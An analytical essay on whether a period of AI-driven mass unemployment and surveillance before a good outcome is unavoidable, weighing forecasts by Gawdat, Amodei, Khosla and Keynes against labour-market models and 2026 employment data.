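# Is a dystopian transition to benevolent AI necessary, or the result of missing governance?

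## What do the forecasts claim, and what would make the bad years necessary?

A dystopian transition to benevolent AI would be years of mass unemployment and mass surveillance between the arrival of powerful AI and a stable good outcome. Powerful AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work and can act on its own for long periods. It is benevolent if its actions reliably benefit people in general, whether or not people remain in control of it. Mass surveillance means monitoring whole populations instead of named suspects.

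Several prominent technologists expect something like this transition. They disagree about how bad it will be, and more sharply about whether anyone could prevent it. If someone could, the bad years would come from a failure of governance; otherwise, the sensible course is to prepare and endure. Governance here means the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use AI and who gains from it.

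### Gawdat's forecast

The most explicit forecast comes from Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's division for speculative projects. He left Google in 2018 and has since written popular books on happiness and AI. He made the forecast in August 2025 on Steven Bartlett's podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*. According to The Singju Post's transcript, *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), Gawdat said that the first signs of the bad period had appeared in 2024, that they would escalate in 2026, and that "a clear slip" would follow in 2027. He expected the bad period to last 12 to 15 years, followed by a utopia of abundance that begins when people hand control to AI completely.

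Gawdat's dates vary. He described the period both as the next 12 to 15 years, which from 2025 would end it between 2037 and 2040, and as a slope that starts in 2027, which would end it between 2039 and 2042. In another interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, he first placed the handover to AI 12 to 15 years away, then later said 5 to 7 years, or 12 at most. He also said in that interview that anyone who claims to know the future is too arrogant. It seems fair to read his figures as an informed guess about speed.

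Gawdat summarizes the changes he expects with the acronym FACE RIPS, which covers freedom, accountability, human connection (and equality), economics, reality, innovation and business, and power; the final S has no entry. Most of his forecast concerns power, freedom and economics. He expects AI to strengthen the people at the top but also to arm small groups, and gives the example of a $3,000 drone that threatens a warship worth hundreds of millions. He predicts that powerful people who fear such threats will respond with surveillance and forced compliance, and that everyone will lose freedom. He also expects AIs and robots to do the work while nearly everyone lives on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to each person. When Bartlett suggested that new jobs would appear, Gawdat called the idea "absolute crap" and pointed to his own start-up, where a handful of people and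 many AIs do what he says would once have taken 350 developers.

Gawdat's definition of dystopia is much vaguer than this. He first offered "adverse circumstances that unfortunately might escalate beyond our control", which would cover almost any bad decade. Bartlett then read out another definition, a terrible society in which people live under fear, control or suffering, and Gawdat accepted it. Neither is easy to check against events. Unemployment and surveillance can be measured, which is why the narrower definition of a dystopian transition relies on them. Gawdat also expects more war, but he blames that on arms makers and the lenders who finance them, an argument that doesn't depend on AI.

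He doesn't blame the technology for any of it. He thinks AI magnifies whatever values people bring to it, and that the ruling value at present is profit. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* reported that he wants governments to regulate how people use AI, not how it is designed, much as the law punishes killing with a hammer but doesn't require hammers that cannot kill.

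This recommendation is odd coming from someone who thinks the outcome is settled, and his whole forecast has the same inconsistency. In *Scary Smart*, his 2021 book on AI, Gawdat still thought people could change the course of events. By August 2025 he was telling Bartlett that there was "no escaping" the short-term dystopia. Yet minutes later he said that changing it was "completely within our hands", though he doubted humanity had the awareness to do so.

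Geoff Nielson, the host of the Info-Tech Research Group interview, pressed Gawdat on whether the path is inevitable if the destination is. Gawdat answered that the dystopia is inevitable because it has already started, but that people can affect how long it lasts and how intense it gets, and that it could be "a blip". He compared himself to a doctor who sees something bad on an X-ray. A late-stage diagnosis isn't a death sentence, he said, and many such patients change how they live, take their medicine and recover. He also hoped for a treaty partway through, which states might agree to out of fear of mutual destruction or in the hope of mutual prosperity.

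These statements are consistent only if "inevitable" means less than it seems to. Nobody can prevent what has already begun, but symptoms in 2024 don't commit the world to another 12 or 15 years. Gawdat agrees, since he allows that the period could be a blip, which would not be a dystopian transition at all. His remaining claim is that people could shorten the period but mostly won't. That may well be right, but it is a different claim from "no escaping", and the evidence for it would have to concern political will more than machines.

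### Amodei, Khosla and Keynes

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the coming years as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". The AI he has in mind is more capable than the minimum definition of powerful AI requires. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could be one or two years away.

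Amodei thinks powerful AI will inevitably arrive and put societies under strain. He argues that the recipe for it is simple, so if one company declined to build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. But he thinks the outcome is still open. He calls the belief in inevitable doom both false and self-fulfilling, and says the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, though humanity might fail and "succumb to slavery and destruction". Gawdat, by contrast, predicts that humanity will fail for a dozen years and then be rescued.

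Amodei allows that policy could have some effect even on the speed of AI development. If democracies deny advanced chips to autocracies, he argues, they gain a few years' lead and can use part of it to build AI more carefully. His proposals for the economy include better data on job losses, company support for employees, and progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular. He sees all of these as ways to gain time.

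Vinod Khosla, a technology investor and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, is more optimistic. In *AI*, an essay on the website of his investment firm, Khosla Ventures, he foresees a world in which goods are so cheap to produce that scarcity disappears, most jobs are gone and people work only if they want to. The transition "may be painful in the short term" for those who lose their jobs, but he thinks well-reasoned policy can ease this pain. He suggests income redistribution, a minimum standard of living, and "transition funds" modelled on Norway's oil fund, which governments could afford if annual growth rose from 2% to 5%. On surveillance, he says the bad outcomes "aren't inevitable", because each country's legislation will shape how AI enters people's lives.

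Khosla describes a dystopia in which a small elite thrives and everyone else faces economic instability, and he says it would arise in a democracy "that drifts without strong policy". This is close to the view that missing governance would cause the bad years. But he firmly opposes slowing AI down, because that would risk losing to China, which he considers a greater danger than AI itself. He also thinks treaties are pointless because nobody can verify how a state uses AI. Gawdat hopes for a treaty, and he and Khosla can't both be right about whether one could work.

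Forecasts of a painful transition followed by plenty are much older than AI. The British economist John Maynard Keynes made one in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published early in the Great Depression. He told his readers that they were suffering from growing pains and warned them of a new disease, "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He considered it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people might work fifteen hours a week, mainly to keep themselves content.

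By Keynes's definition, technological unemployment occurs when we find ways to save labour faster than we find new uses for it, so the phase is temporary only if the new uses catch up. He expected living standards to become four to eight times as high within a century, which needs growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year, and he thought the change would come gradually and without catastrophe. Amodei thinks powerful AI might sustain growth of 10% to 20% a year. At those rates an economy grows eightfold in about 11 to 22 years, which is roughly the length of Gawdat's bad period. The readjustment Keynes spread over a century would then have to happen within part of one working life.

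Keynes also attached conditions to his forecast, which people who share his optimism tend to leave out. He thought the economic problem might be solved within a century if there were no important wars and no important rise in population. The pace would depend on population control, the avoidance of wars and civil strife, a willingness to leave scientific matters to science, and the rate at which societies save and invest. At least three of these are matters of collective choice. His list doesn't include how the gains are shared, so the abundance he predicted could arrive without reaching most people. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* identifies this gap in the forecast, noting that the well-off have taken most of the gains from higher productivity since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling.

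### The argument in five premises

Put together, the forecasts suggest an argument with five premises.

1. Developers build powerful AI within a few years.
2. Powerful AI takes over paid work faster than new jobs appear, and mass unemployment lasts for years.
3. The few who own or command the AI gain power over everyone else and use it for mass surveillance.
4. Competition keeps every developer and government from holding back, so nobody prevents the unemployment or the surveillance.
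5. The period ends, and a stable good outcome under benevolent AI follows.

Gawdat is the only one of the three living forecasters who comes near to asserting all five.

| Premise | Gawdat | Amodei | Khosla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powerful AI arrives | In 2 to 3 years | Perhaps in 1 to 2 years, very probably within a few | Over the next decade |
| Mass unemployment | Yes; new jobs won't make up for it | Probably, with a short-term shock of unprecedented size | Most jobs go eventually; new ones may appear for 5 to 20 years |
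| Mass surveillance | Yes, and he sees no way to fix it | A grave danger that the law should forbid | Not inevitable; each country's laws will decide |
| Competition blocks restraint | Yes, though a treaty may come partway | It rules out stopping and allows a slight slowdown | It makes slowing down too dangerous |
| A good ending | Yes, once AI is in control | Good odds if people act well | Yes, with the right policies |

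Amodei, Khosla and Gawdat agree most on capability and competition, and least on surveillance. Amodei's company sells AI, Khosla invests in technology, and Gawdat is building an AI start-up, so the belief that nobody can stop the technology is convenient for all three. The belief may still be true, but their agreement is weaker evidence for it than agreement among people with nothing to gain would be.

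The premises about capability, unemployment, surveillance and a good ending together describe a dystopian transition. The competition premise is supposed to explain why nobody could avoid one. It relies on competitive pressure, the incentive to build or deploy AI sooner, or with fewer safeguards, because a rival may do so first. Without this premise, the others describe a danger that people might or might not avert.

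The premise also doesn't separate restraint in building AI from restraint in how a country uses it and shares the proceeds. Khosla and Amodei both argue that rivalry makes it very hard to hold back from building. But a government that felt it had to race could still tax AI profits or forbid its police to track everyone. Khosla's position depends on this distinction, since he wants to build at full speed and also wants redistribution and legal limits on surveillance. Gawdat's hammer example also supports the distinction. Showing that there is a race to build AI is therefore not enough to show that the bad years must follow.

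### Necessary and contingent

In ordinary speech, "inevitable" can mean that something will happen, that earlier events caused it, or that nobody could have stopped it. In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem defines necessity more precisely, as a matter of degree. The less sensitive an event is to initial conditions, the more necessary and the less contingent it is. A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, while a marble on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side, depending on something as slight as a breath of air. Gravity causes both results, but only the first is necessary in Ben-Menahem's sense.

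The account is useful for thinking about AI because it separates causation from necessity. Showing that competition would cause the bad years doesn't show that they are unavoidable. The account also lets us say that human action can make a difference without first settling whether people have free will. And it makes necessity a matter of degree, so a forecaster can say that the bad years are fairly hard to avoid, which is more reasonable and more useful than saying there is "no escaping" them.

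How necessary an event looks also depends on how one describes it, as Ben-Menahem discusses in a later chapter, *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009). "AI disrupts many people's work" would come true under almost any policy. "Mass unemployment and mass surveillance begin in 2027 and last more than a decade" is far more specific, so many more things could prevent it. In his answer to Nielson, Gawdat offers evidence that something has started, which supports the broad description, but he then applies the word "inevitable" to the narrow one.

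Northcott (2026), in *Historical Necessity*, also defines necessity by causal sensitivity, and concludes that necessity is relative and belongs to explanations of history rather than to history itself. Whether an outcome is necessary depends on which conditions are allowed to vary. If the only thing that varies is whether Google or OpenAI leads the race, the bad years might look close to certain, because the loser would have done much the same as the winner. If tax law and surveillance law can vary as well, the bad years could look less certain.

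For a question about policy, an outcome is necessary if it would happen under every course of action realistically open to governments and developers, and contingent if it would happen under only some of them.

We need a test for which alternatives count as realistic. Otherwise one side can win by imagining a perfect world government and the other by refusing to imagine anything. Ben-Menahem argues in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* that nobody can do without alternatives to what actually happened, because we judge which factors made a difference by comparing them. Bakaiev (2019), in *The (Im)possible Ways of History*, describes the philosopher Julian Reiss's test for which alternatives deserve more attention. An imagined cause should leave most of the known record in place, and the conditions that would have made it likely should have been present. A treaty that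 abolishes all AI by next spring fails that test badly. A tax on AI companies or a ban on domestic mass surveillance does much better, because the head of a leading AI company has already publicly supported both ideas.

Most forecasts don't separate the chance of a dystopian transition if policy stays roughly as it is from the chance under the best policy that is realistically achievable. A high first probability makes a forecast alarming, but only a high second one supports the claim that the bad years are necessary. For example, two people who both put the first probability at 70% are equally worried about the present course, but the one who puts the second at 65% thinks governance hardly matters, while the one who puts it at 10% thinks governance matters enormously.

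A third number explains how the confusion arises. Call the chance under current policy *c*, the chance under the best realistic policy *b*, and the chance that governments and developers adopt that policy *q*. If those are the only two options, the overall chance of the bad years is

*q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *c*.

With *c* at 70%, *b* at 10% and *q* at 10%, the overall chance comes to 64%. The forecaster is right to expect the bad years, but that doesn't make them necessary. Gawdat gives no such numbers, but this pattern fits his remarks best. He thinks the remedy exists but doubts that people will take it, which amounts to a low *q*.

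A defender of necessity can reply that a policy nobody will adopt isn't realistically available, so a low enough *q* amounts to necessity. This is partly right, but unwillingness differs from inability because it can change when voters get angry or a disaster frightens a government. It can also harden when respected people announce that nothing will help, which is presumably part of what Amodei means by a self-fulfilling belief. The reply is strongest when each actor would gladly hold back if the others did but none dares to go first, because unwillingness then works much like inability. The competition premise describes this situation, so most of the case for necessity rests on that premise.

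### Putting numbers on the premises

An argument with five plausible premises can be less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose each premise has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so someone who finds each premise convincing should still think it about twice as likely that at least one is false.

The premises are not independent, though. If 80% is the chance of each premise taken alone, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if they all fail in the same futures, and 0 if no two fail in the same future, because five separate 20% chances of failure add up to 100%.

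The first four premises are probably correlated. Mass unemployment from AI is much more likely if powerful AI exists. It would also make power easier to concentrate because, as Amodei points out, democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the population. Competition both advances AI capability and weakens safeguards. If, for example, powerful AI has an 80% chance and each of the next three premises has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 58%. It would be about 41% if the four were independent and each had an 80% chance.

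A good ending, by contrast, may be less likely after the bad years. People who own the AI and can watch everyone else would be well placed to keep things as they are, and the result could be lock-in, a situation that is very hard to reverse even if most people want to. If the chance of a good ending after such years is still 80%, the probability that the whole argument holds is about 47%, but it falls to 29% if that chance is 50%. These probabilities can be multiplied without assuming that the premises are independent, as long as each one is the chance of a premise given that the earlier ones are true.

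These totals measure the chance that the entire argument is correct, including its claim that competition prevents restraint. The chance that the bad years happen is a separate quantity, because even if that claim is false, government neglect could still lead to mass unemployment and surveillance, and the bad years would then happen without being necessary.

To argue that the bad years are necessary, a forecaster would have to re-estimate the probabilities for a world where governments and developers do the best they realistically can. If good law cut the chance of mass surveillance from 90% to 20% and changed nothing else, the combined probability of the first four premises would fall from 58% to 13%. A country with mass unemployment and no mass surveillance would still have a serious problem, but its people would be freer to organise and vote for a remedy.

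## Must powerful AI cause mass unemployment?

Machines have been taking over paid work for more than two centuries, and most people who want a job still have one. Anyone who predicts that powerful AI will cause mass unemployment therefore has to show both that it could do people's jobs and that, for years, it would take work away faster than new work appears.

### How automation changes the demand for labour

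Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) give a now-standard account among economists in *Automation and New Tasks*. They treat production as a set of tasks that people or machines can do, and ask how demand for labour changes when machines take over some of them.

Suppose a firm prepares tax returns, and each return takes ten hours of labour at $50 an hour, or $500. Software then automates five of those hours. This is displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to machines before counting any new work. If the firm sold the same number of returns, it would need only half its staff.

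But each return is now cheaper to prepare. If the software costs $50 per return, the total cost falls from $500 to $300. If the firm cuts its price to match, it sells more returns, and each one still takes five hours of someone's time, so demand for the remaining human tasks goes up. Customers also spend some of what they save on other things, which supports jobs elsewhere. Economists call this the productivity effect.

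To keep all its staff, the firm would have to sell twice as many returns. With a 40% price cut, that takes a price elasticity of about 1.36, meaning sales rise by roughly 1.36% for each 1% fall in price. Many products could have an elasticity that high. If the software cost $225 per return instead, the price would fall by only 5%, and the firm would need an elasticity of about 13.5, which is hardly plausible for any product. So software that is barely cheaper than a person can be worse for workers than software that is far cheaper. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* states the general rule that demand for labour falls when the displacement effect is larger than the productivity effect.

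Even when employment doesn't fall, workers get a smaller share of the proceeds. In the example, wages fall from 100% of the cost of a return to 83% ($250 of $300). Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation always reduces the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, and may reduce labour demand even as it raises productivity.

New tasks that people do better than machines counteract displacement by raising both the labour share and the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. It is not guaranteed to keep pace with displacement. They attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

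### Amodei's case that AI is different

Amodei accepts this account of the past. He notes that farming once employed most of the population and now employs 1% or 2%, because people moved to factories and later offices. But he would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same course, and gives four reasons.

Powerful AI could cause mass unemployment partly because it is improving so quickly. Within two years, AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, and people can't change occupation at that rate. Amodei grants that speed alone wouldn't stop the labour market from eventually recovering, but it would make the transition more painful.

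Amodei's argument about breadth is more serious, because it bears on the reinstatement effect. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field could normally try another, but AI may disrupt all three at once. It would also be good at many of the new jobs that people would otherwise move into. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, new tasks help workers only if people have an advantage in them, and Amodei doubts that people will keep that advantage for long.

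He also thinks AI is advancing from mediocre cognitive work to very strong work. Retraining improves people's skills much more than their general ability, so he fears that people with lower cognitive ability could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". The evidence for this is mixed so far. In the payroll data below, the US workers who have fared worst are young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and many of those occupations require a degree. The harm so far therefore seems to depend more on inexperience than on low ability.

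The remaining reason concerns the tasks a machine can't do, which keep people useful. A machine that makes widgets may still need someone to load the raw material, and if loading is 1% of the effort, each worker can now make a hundred times as many widgets. AI companies, however, look for the tasks each model can't do and train the next one to do them. In the tax example, the software would take over the last five hours too, and extra sales would then create no work for preparers.

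Amodei considers four replies to his argument. The most common is that businesses adopt technology slowly. He allows for this by giving one to five years for AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs, even though he expects powerful AI sooner. He adds that start-ups can help slow companies adopt AI, or replace them. But companies can adopt AI quickly without displacing workers, because reorganising around it can take years. In Denmark, as described below, most employers in the occupations most open to AI had adopted chatbots within two years, and the researchers found no change in total hours or pay.

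Another reply is that people will move into physical work, and for now AI is adding some. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) credits AI investment with helping manufacturing gain 13,000 jobs that month, while construction gained 8,000. These gains are small, and a data centre needs far fewer people once it is finished. Amodei expects AI to speed up robotics too, so physical work would delay unemployment, but perhaps not for long. That is plausible, though robots have to be manufactured, installed and repaired, which takes longer than updating software.

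Some customers prefer a human. Amodei is less sure here, but he points out that many people already find AI more patient than a therapist, and that the preference would have to support nearly the whole workforce. If somebody pays for the work, a society in which everyone wants a human teacher or nurse could employ a great many people.

Comparative advantage is the argument against inevitable mass unemployment that is hardest to dismiss. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its lead will be larger in some tasks than in others, so it makes sense to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even small costs of dealing with humans could cancel the gains from trade, and that wages might be very low even if some gains remained.

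His point about wages seems right, because an employer who cares only about cost won't pay a person more for a task than it costs to have AI do it equally well. If AI can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for ten cents, a human bookkeeper can't earn more than ten cents for that hour. Comparative advantage keeps wages up only while computing power is scarce, since using computers for bookkeeping is expensive when they could be doing more valuable work. As companies build more computers, that expense falls, and so does the most a human bookkeeper can earn.

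### When jobs remain but wages fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) use an economic model to simulate four paths towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task people do at work. The paths differ in how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
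| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | Gradual | Total wages rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then slower progress | They collapse, then recover and grow again |

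Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Automation lowers wages because the same number of people compete for fewer tasks. More capital raises wages because better-equipped workers produce more in their remaining tasks. If automation gets too far ahead, wages can fall even if machines never take over every task.

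In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages fall for a while because there isn't yet enough capital for the available labour. They recover because investment catches up and automation slows, leaving people with some tasks. This is the closest the model comes to Gawdat's bad years followed by better ones. In the two AGI scenarios, people keep no tasks and wages collapse. Labour and computing power then earn equal returns, which is the ceiling on pay from the bookkeeping example. If full automation takes 20 years instead of 5, wages fall later but still fall.

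The simulations show what would follow from a given pace of automation. They don't predict the pace itself, which Korinek and Suh set through their assumptions about how complex human tasks are. Someone who thinks AI won't be able to do a fair number of tasks for decades has no reason to expect either of the AGI scenarios.

In models of this kind, wages adjust until everyone who wants to work can do so, so a fall in the value of labour lowers pay rather than raising unemployment. Real economies have minimum wages, savings and benefits. If a person's work is worth less than the legal minimum, the job disappears. If it is worth less than the available benefits, the person may leave it. Where none of these apply, people may keep working for very little. The law therefore partly determines whether a collapse in the value of labour leads to mass unemployment or mass low pay, and a forecast of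 mass unemployment could be wrong even if workers fare as badly as the forecaster feared.

### How much job loss would it take?

The unemployment rate depends on how fast people lose jobs and how fast they find new ones. Let *s* be the share of employed people who lose their jobs each month and *f* the share of unemployed people who find one. If *u* is the unemployment rate, then *s*(1 − *u*) of the labour force becomes unemployed each month and *f* × *u* finds work. The rate is steady when the two flows are equal, which gives

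*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

The values in this table are illustrations, not estimates or forecasts.

| Monthly job loss (*s*) | Monthly job finding (*f*) | Steady unemployment rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2% | 27% | 4.3% |
| 1.7% | 27% | 5.9% |
| 1.2% | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| 1.7% | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| 6.75% | 27% | 20% |
| 1.2% | 4.8% | 20% |

For unemployment to reach 20% through job losses alone, with people finding work as quickly as before, employers would have to shed 6.75% of all workers every month, more than five times the starting rate. A single wave of layoffs wouldn't be enough, because at a monthly job-finding rate of 27%, about half of the extra unemployment disappears in two months.

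Unemployment can reach the same level with no extra layoffs. If *f* falls to 4.8%, the average search lasts about 21 months instead of fewer than four, and the unemployment rate climbs towards 20%, reaching about 16% within two years. So Amodei's argument about breadth matters more for mass unemployment than the number of jobs AI eliminates. The economy can absorb very large job losses if displaced workers can find other work, but if AI has taken those other jobs too, even ordinary turnover leaves many people out of work.

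*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a projection from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs over the next decade. It also estimates that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. Spread evenly over the decade, 11 million is roughly 92,000 people a month, or 0.06% of those employed. In the formula, this raises unemployment from 4.3% to 4.4%. If all 11 million workers had to change jobs within one year, unemployment would settle at about 6.1% for as long as losses continued at that pace.

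Those figures assume that displaced people find work as easily as everyone else, which Ramírez and colleagues give good reason to doubt. Only about one in seven displaced people could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate, so a secretary, for example, couldn't become a nurse in four months. The projection is still far from mass unemployment, but it also assumes much more gradual change than Amodei expects.

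The formula leaves out people who stop looking for work and people looking for their first job. It also depends only on the ratio of *s* to *f*. If both fall by a quarter, unemployment stays at 4.3%, but unemployed people take longer to find work. Something like this seems to have happened in the United States.

### The evidence up to December 2026

The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell because people left the labour force, which, according to Rainey, shrank by 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reproduces the official figures, puts the number of unemployed at 6.9 million and the share of adults in work at 59.3%.

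Adding the missing million to the unemployed would raise the unemployment rate to only about 4.6%. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, thinks the economy is at or near full employment, with few idle people left to hire. But hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than before. A weak month for hiring does not point to AI in particular. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

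National averages could easily hide an effect on a small group. The best-known study to look for one, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for firms with more than 26 million US workers. It follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

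Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in the other occupations (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

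Almost all of this came from employers hiring fewer young workers into the most exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations left or lost their jobs no more often than others did, though Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. Since 2022, firms have been both hiring and losing fewer people. When that happens, the unemployment rate hardly moves and people with jobs are fairly safe, but a first job is harder to find.

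It is much less clear how much of the gap AI caused, but several results point to AI. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It has also kept growing since interest rates peaked, and *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that rates are a poor explanation for a decline concentrated in entry-level hiring.

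Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. In a slightly different comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of people in each occupation with degrees cuts this relative decline to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Something else may be hurting young graduates. AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for degrees removes part of AI's effect.

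Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Summarizing the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates accounting for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. They call the results descriptive, which seems accurate.

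Researchers in Denmark could test this more directly because they could see who uses AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, across 11 occupations including software development, accounting and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these changed for adopters and non-adopters after chatbots arrived. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out any larger than 2%.

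About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% at workplaces that didn't. These new tasks are an early stage of the reinstatement effect, at least on a small scale. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment was falling in exposed occupations in Denmark, much as in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is the best evidence that something other than AI caused much of the American gap. It isn't decisive, because a firm may stop hiring juniors in anticipation of AI it hasn't yet adopted, or lose business to a rival that has already adopted it. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents that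 can finish long tasks alone were in wide use, and the American gap has grown since then.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US gave a larger number in a November 2026 report on white-collar work. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), which describes the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

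The 700,000 is an actual decline, but the other 800,000 or so is an estimate of how many more jobs there would have been if the old trend had continued. The report's researchers say that firms never hired these workers, and that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level postings were 3% to 8% below their recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy they had barely changed, which is consistent with AI having a modest effect.

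Remote work is another possible cause, since beginners are harder to train at a distance. McKinsey Quarterly cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who think remote work accounts for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. It also cites researchers at Yale's Budget Lab who find no clear effect of AI on the economy as a whole. Remote work explains less in the ADP data, where controlling for it reduces the relative decline from 18 points to 15.

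Many people whom firms don't hire seem to take worse jobs instead. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, employment was initially down 5 percentage points and earnings were down 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. The unemployment rate doesn't capture lower earnings, so it can miss a good deal of harm.

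The evidence on pay is conflicting, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have adjusted through employment rather than base pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, report the reverse. Across 321 occupations, real wage growth fell 6.7% after 2023 in those that use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The effect was largest for low earners, and the fall was 24.3% for service workers. It is a little hard to see why AI would affect service workers so much more than the office workers who use it all day, so there may be another cause.

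### The predictions and their dates

In 2025, Amodei said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and, as Humlum and Vestergaard record, that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% over the same period. That period runs from 2026 to 2030 and is now near the end of its first year. Nothing close to either figure has happened, but Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, so this doesn't contradict him.

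His two numbers don't fit together very well. With 6.9 million people unemployed at a rate of 4.0%, the US labour force is about 172 million. Unemployment of 10% would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work, and 20% would mean almost 28 million more. Suppose that a third of the 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the Burning Glass count are entry-level, which is a guess. If half of those jobs disappeared and none of the 5.3 million people who lost them found other work, unemployment would rise to about 7%. A broader definition of white-collar work would raise that figure. But to reach 20%, AI would also have to displace many experienced or manual workers, or make it much harder for everyone to find work.

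In September 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, published less extreme possibilities for how the US job market might change under three levels of disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports a possible loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years. On the same count, that is 6.4 million jobs, and the unemployment rate would be just under 8% if nobody who lost one found other work. That rate would be comparable to a severe recession's, and the people who lost their jobs would be fairly easy to identify.

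Gawdat's dates are closer, with escalation in 2026 and a clear slip in 2027. Conditions did worsen for young workers in exposed occupations between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Overall, unemployment is 4.0% and employment is holding up, although hiring is weak, which could have several causes. The record for 2026 gives very little support to his forecast of mass unemployment, and his forecast for 2027 can't be tested yet.

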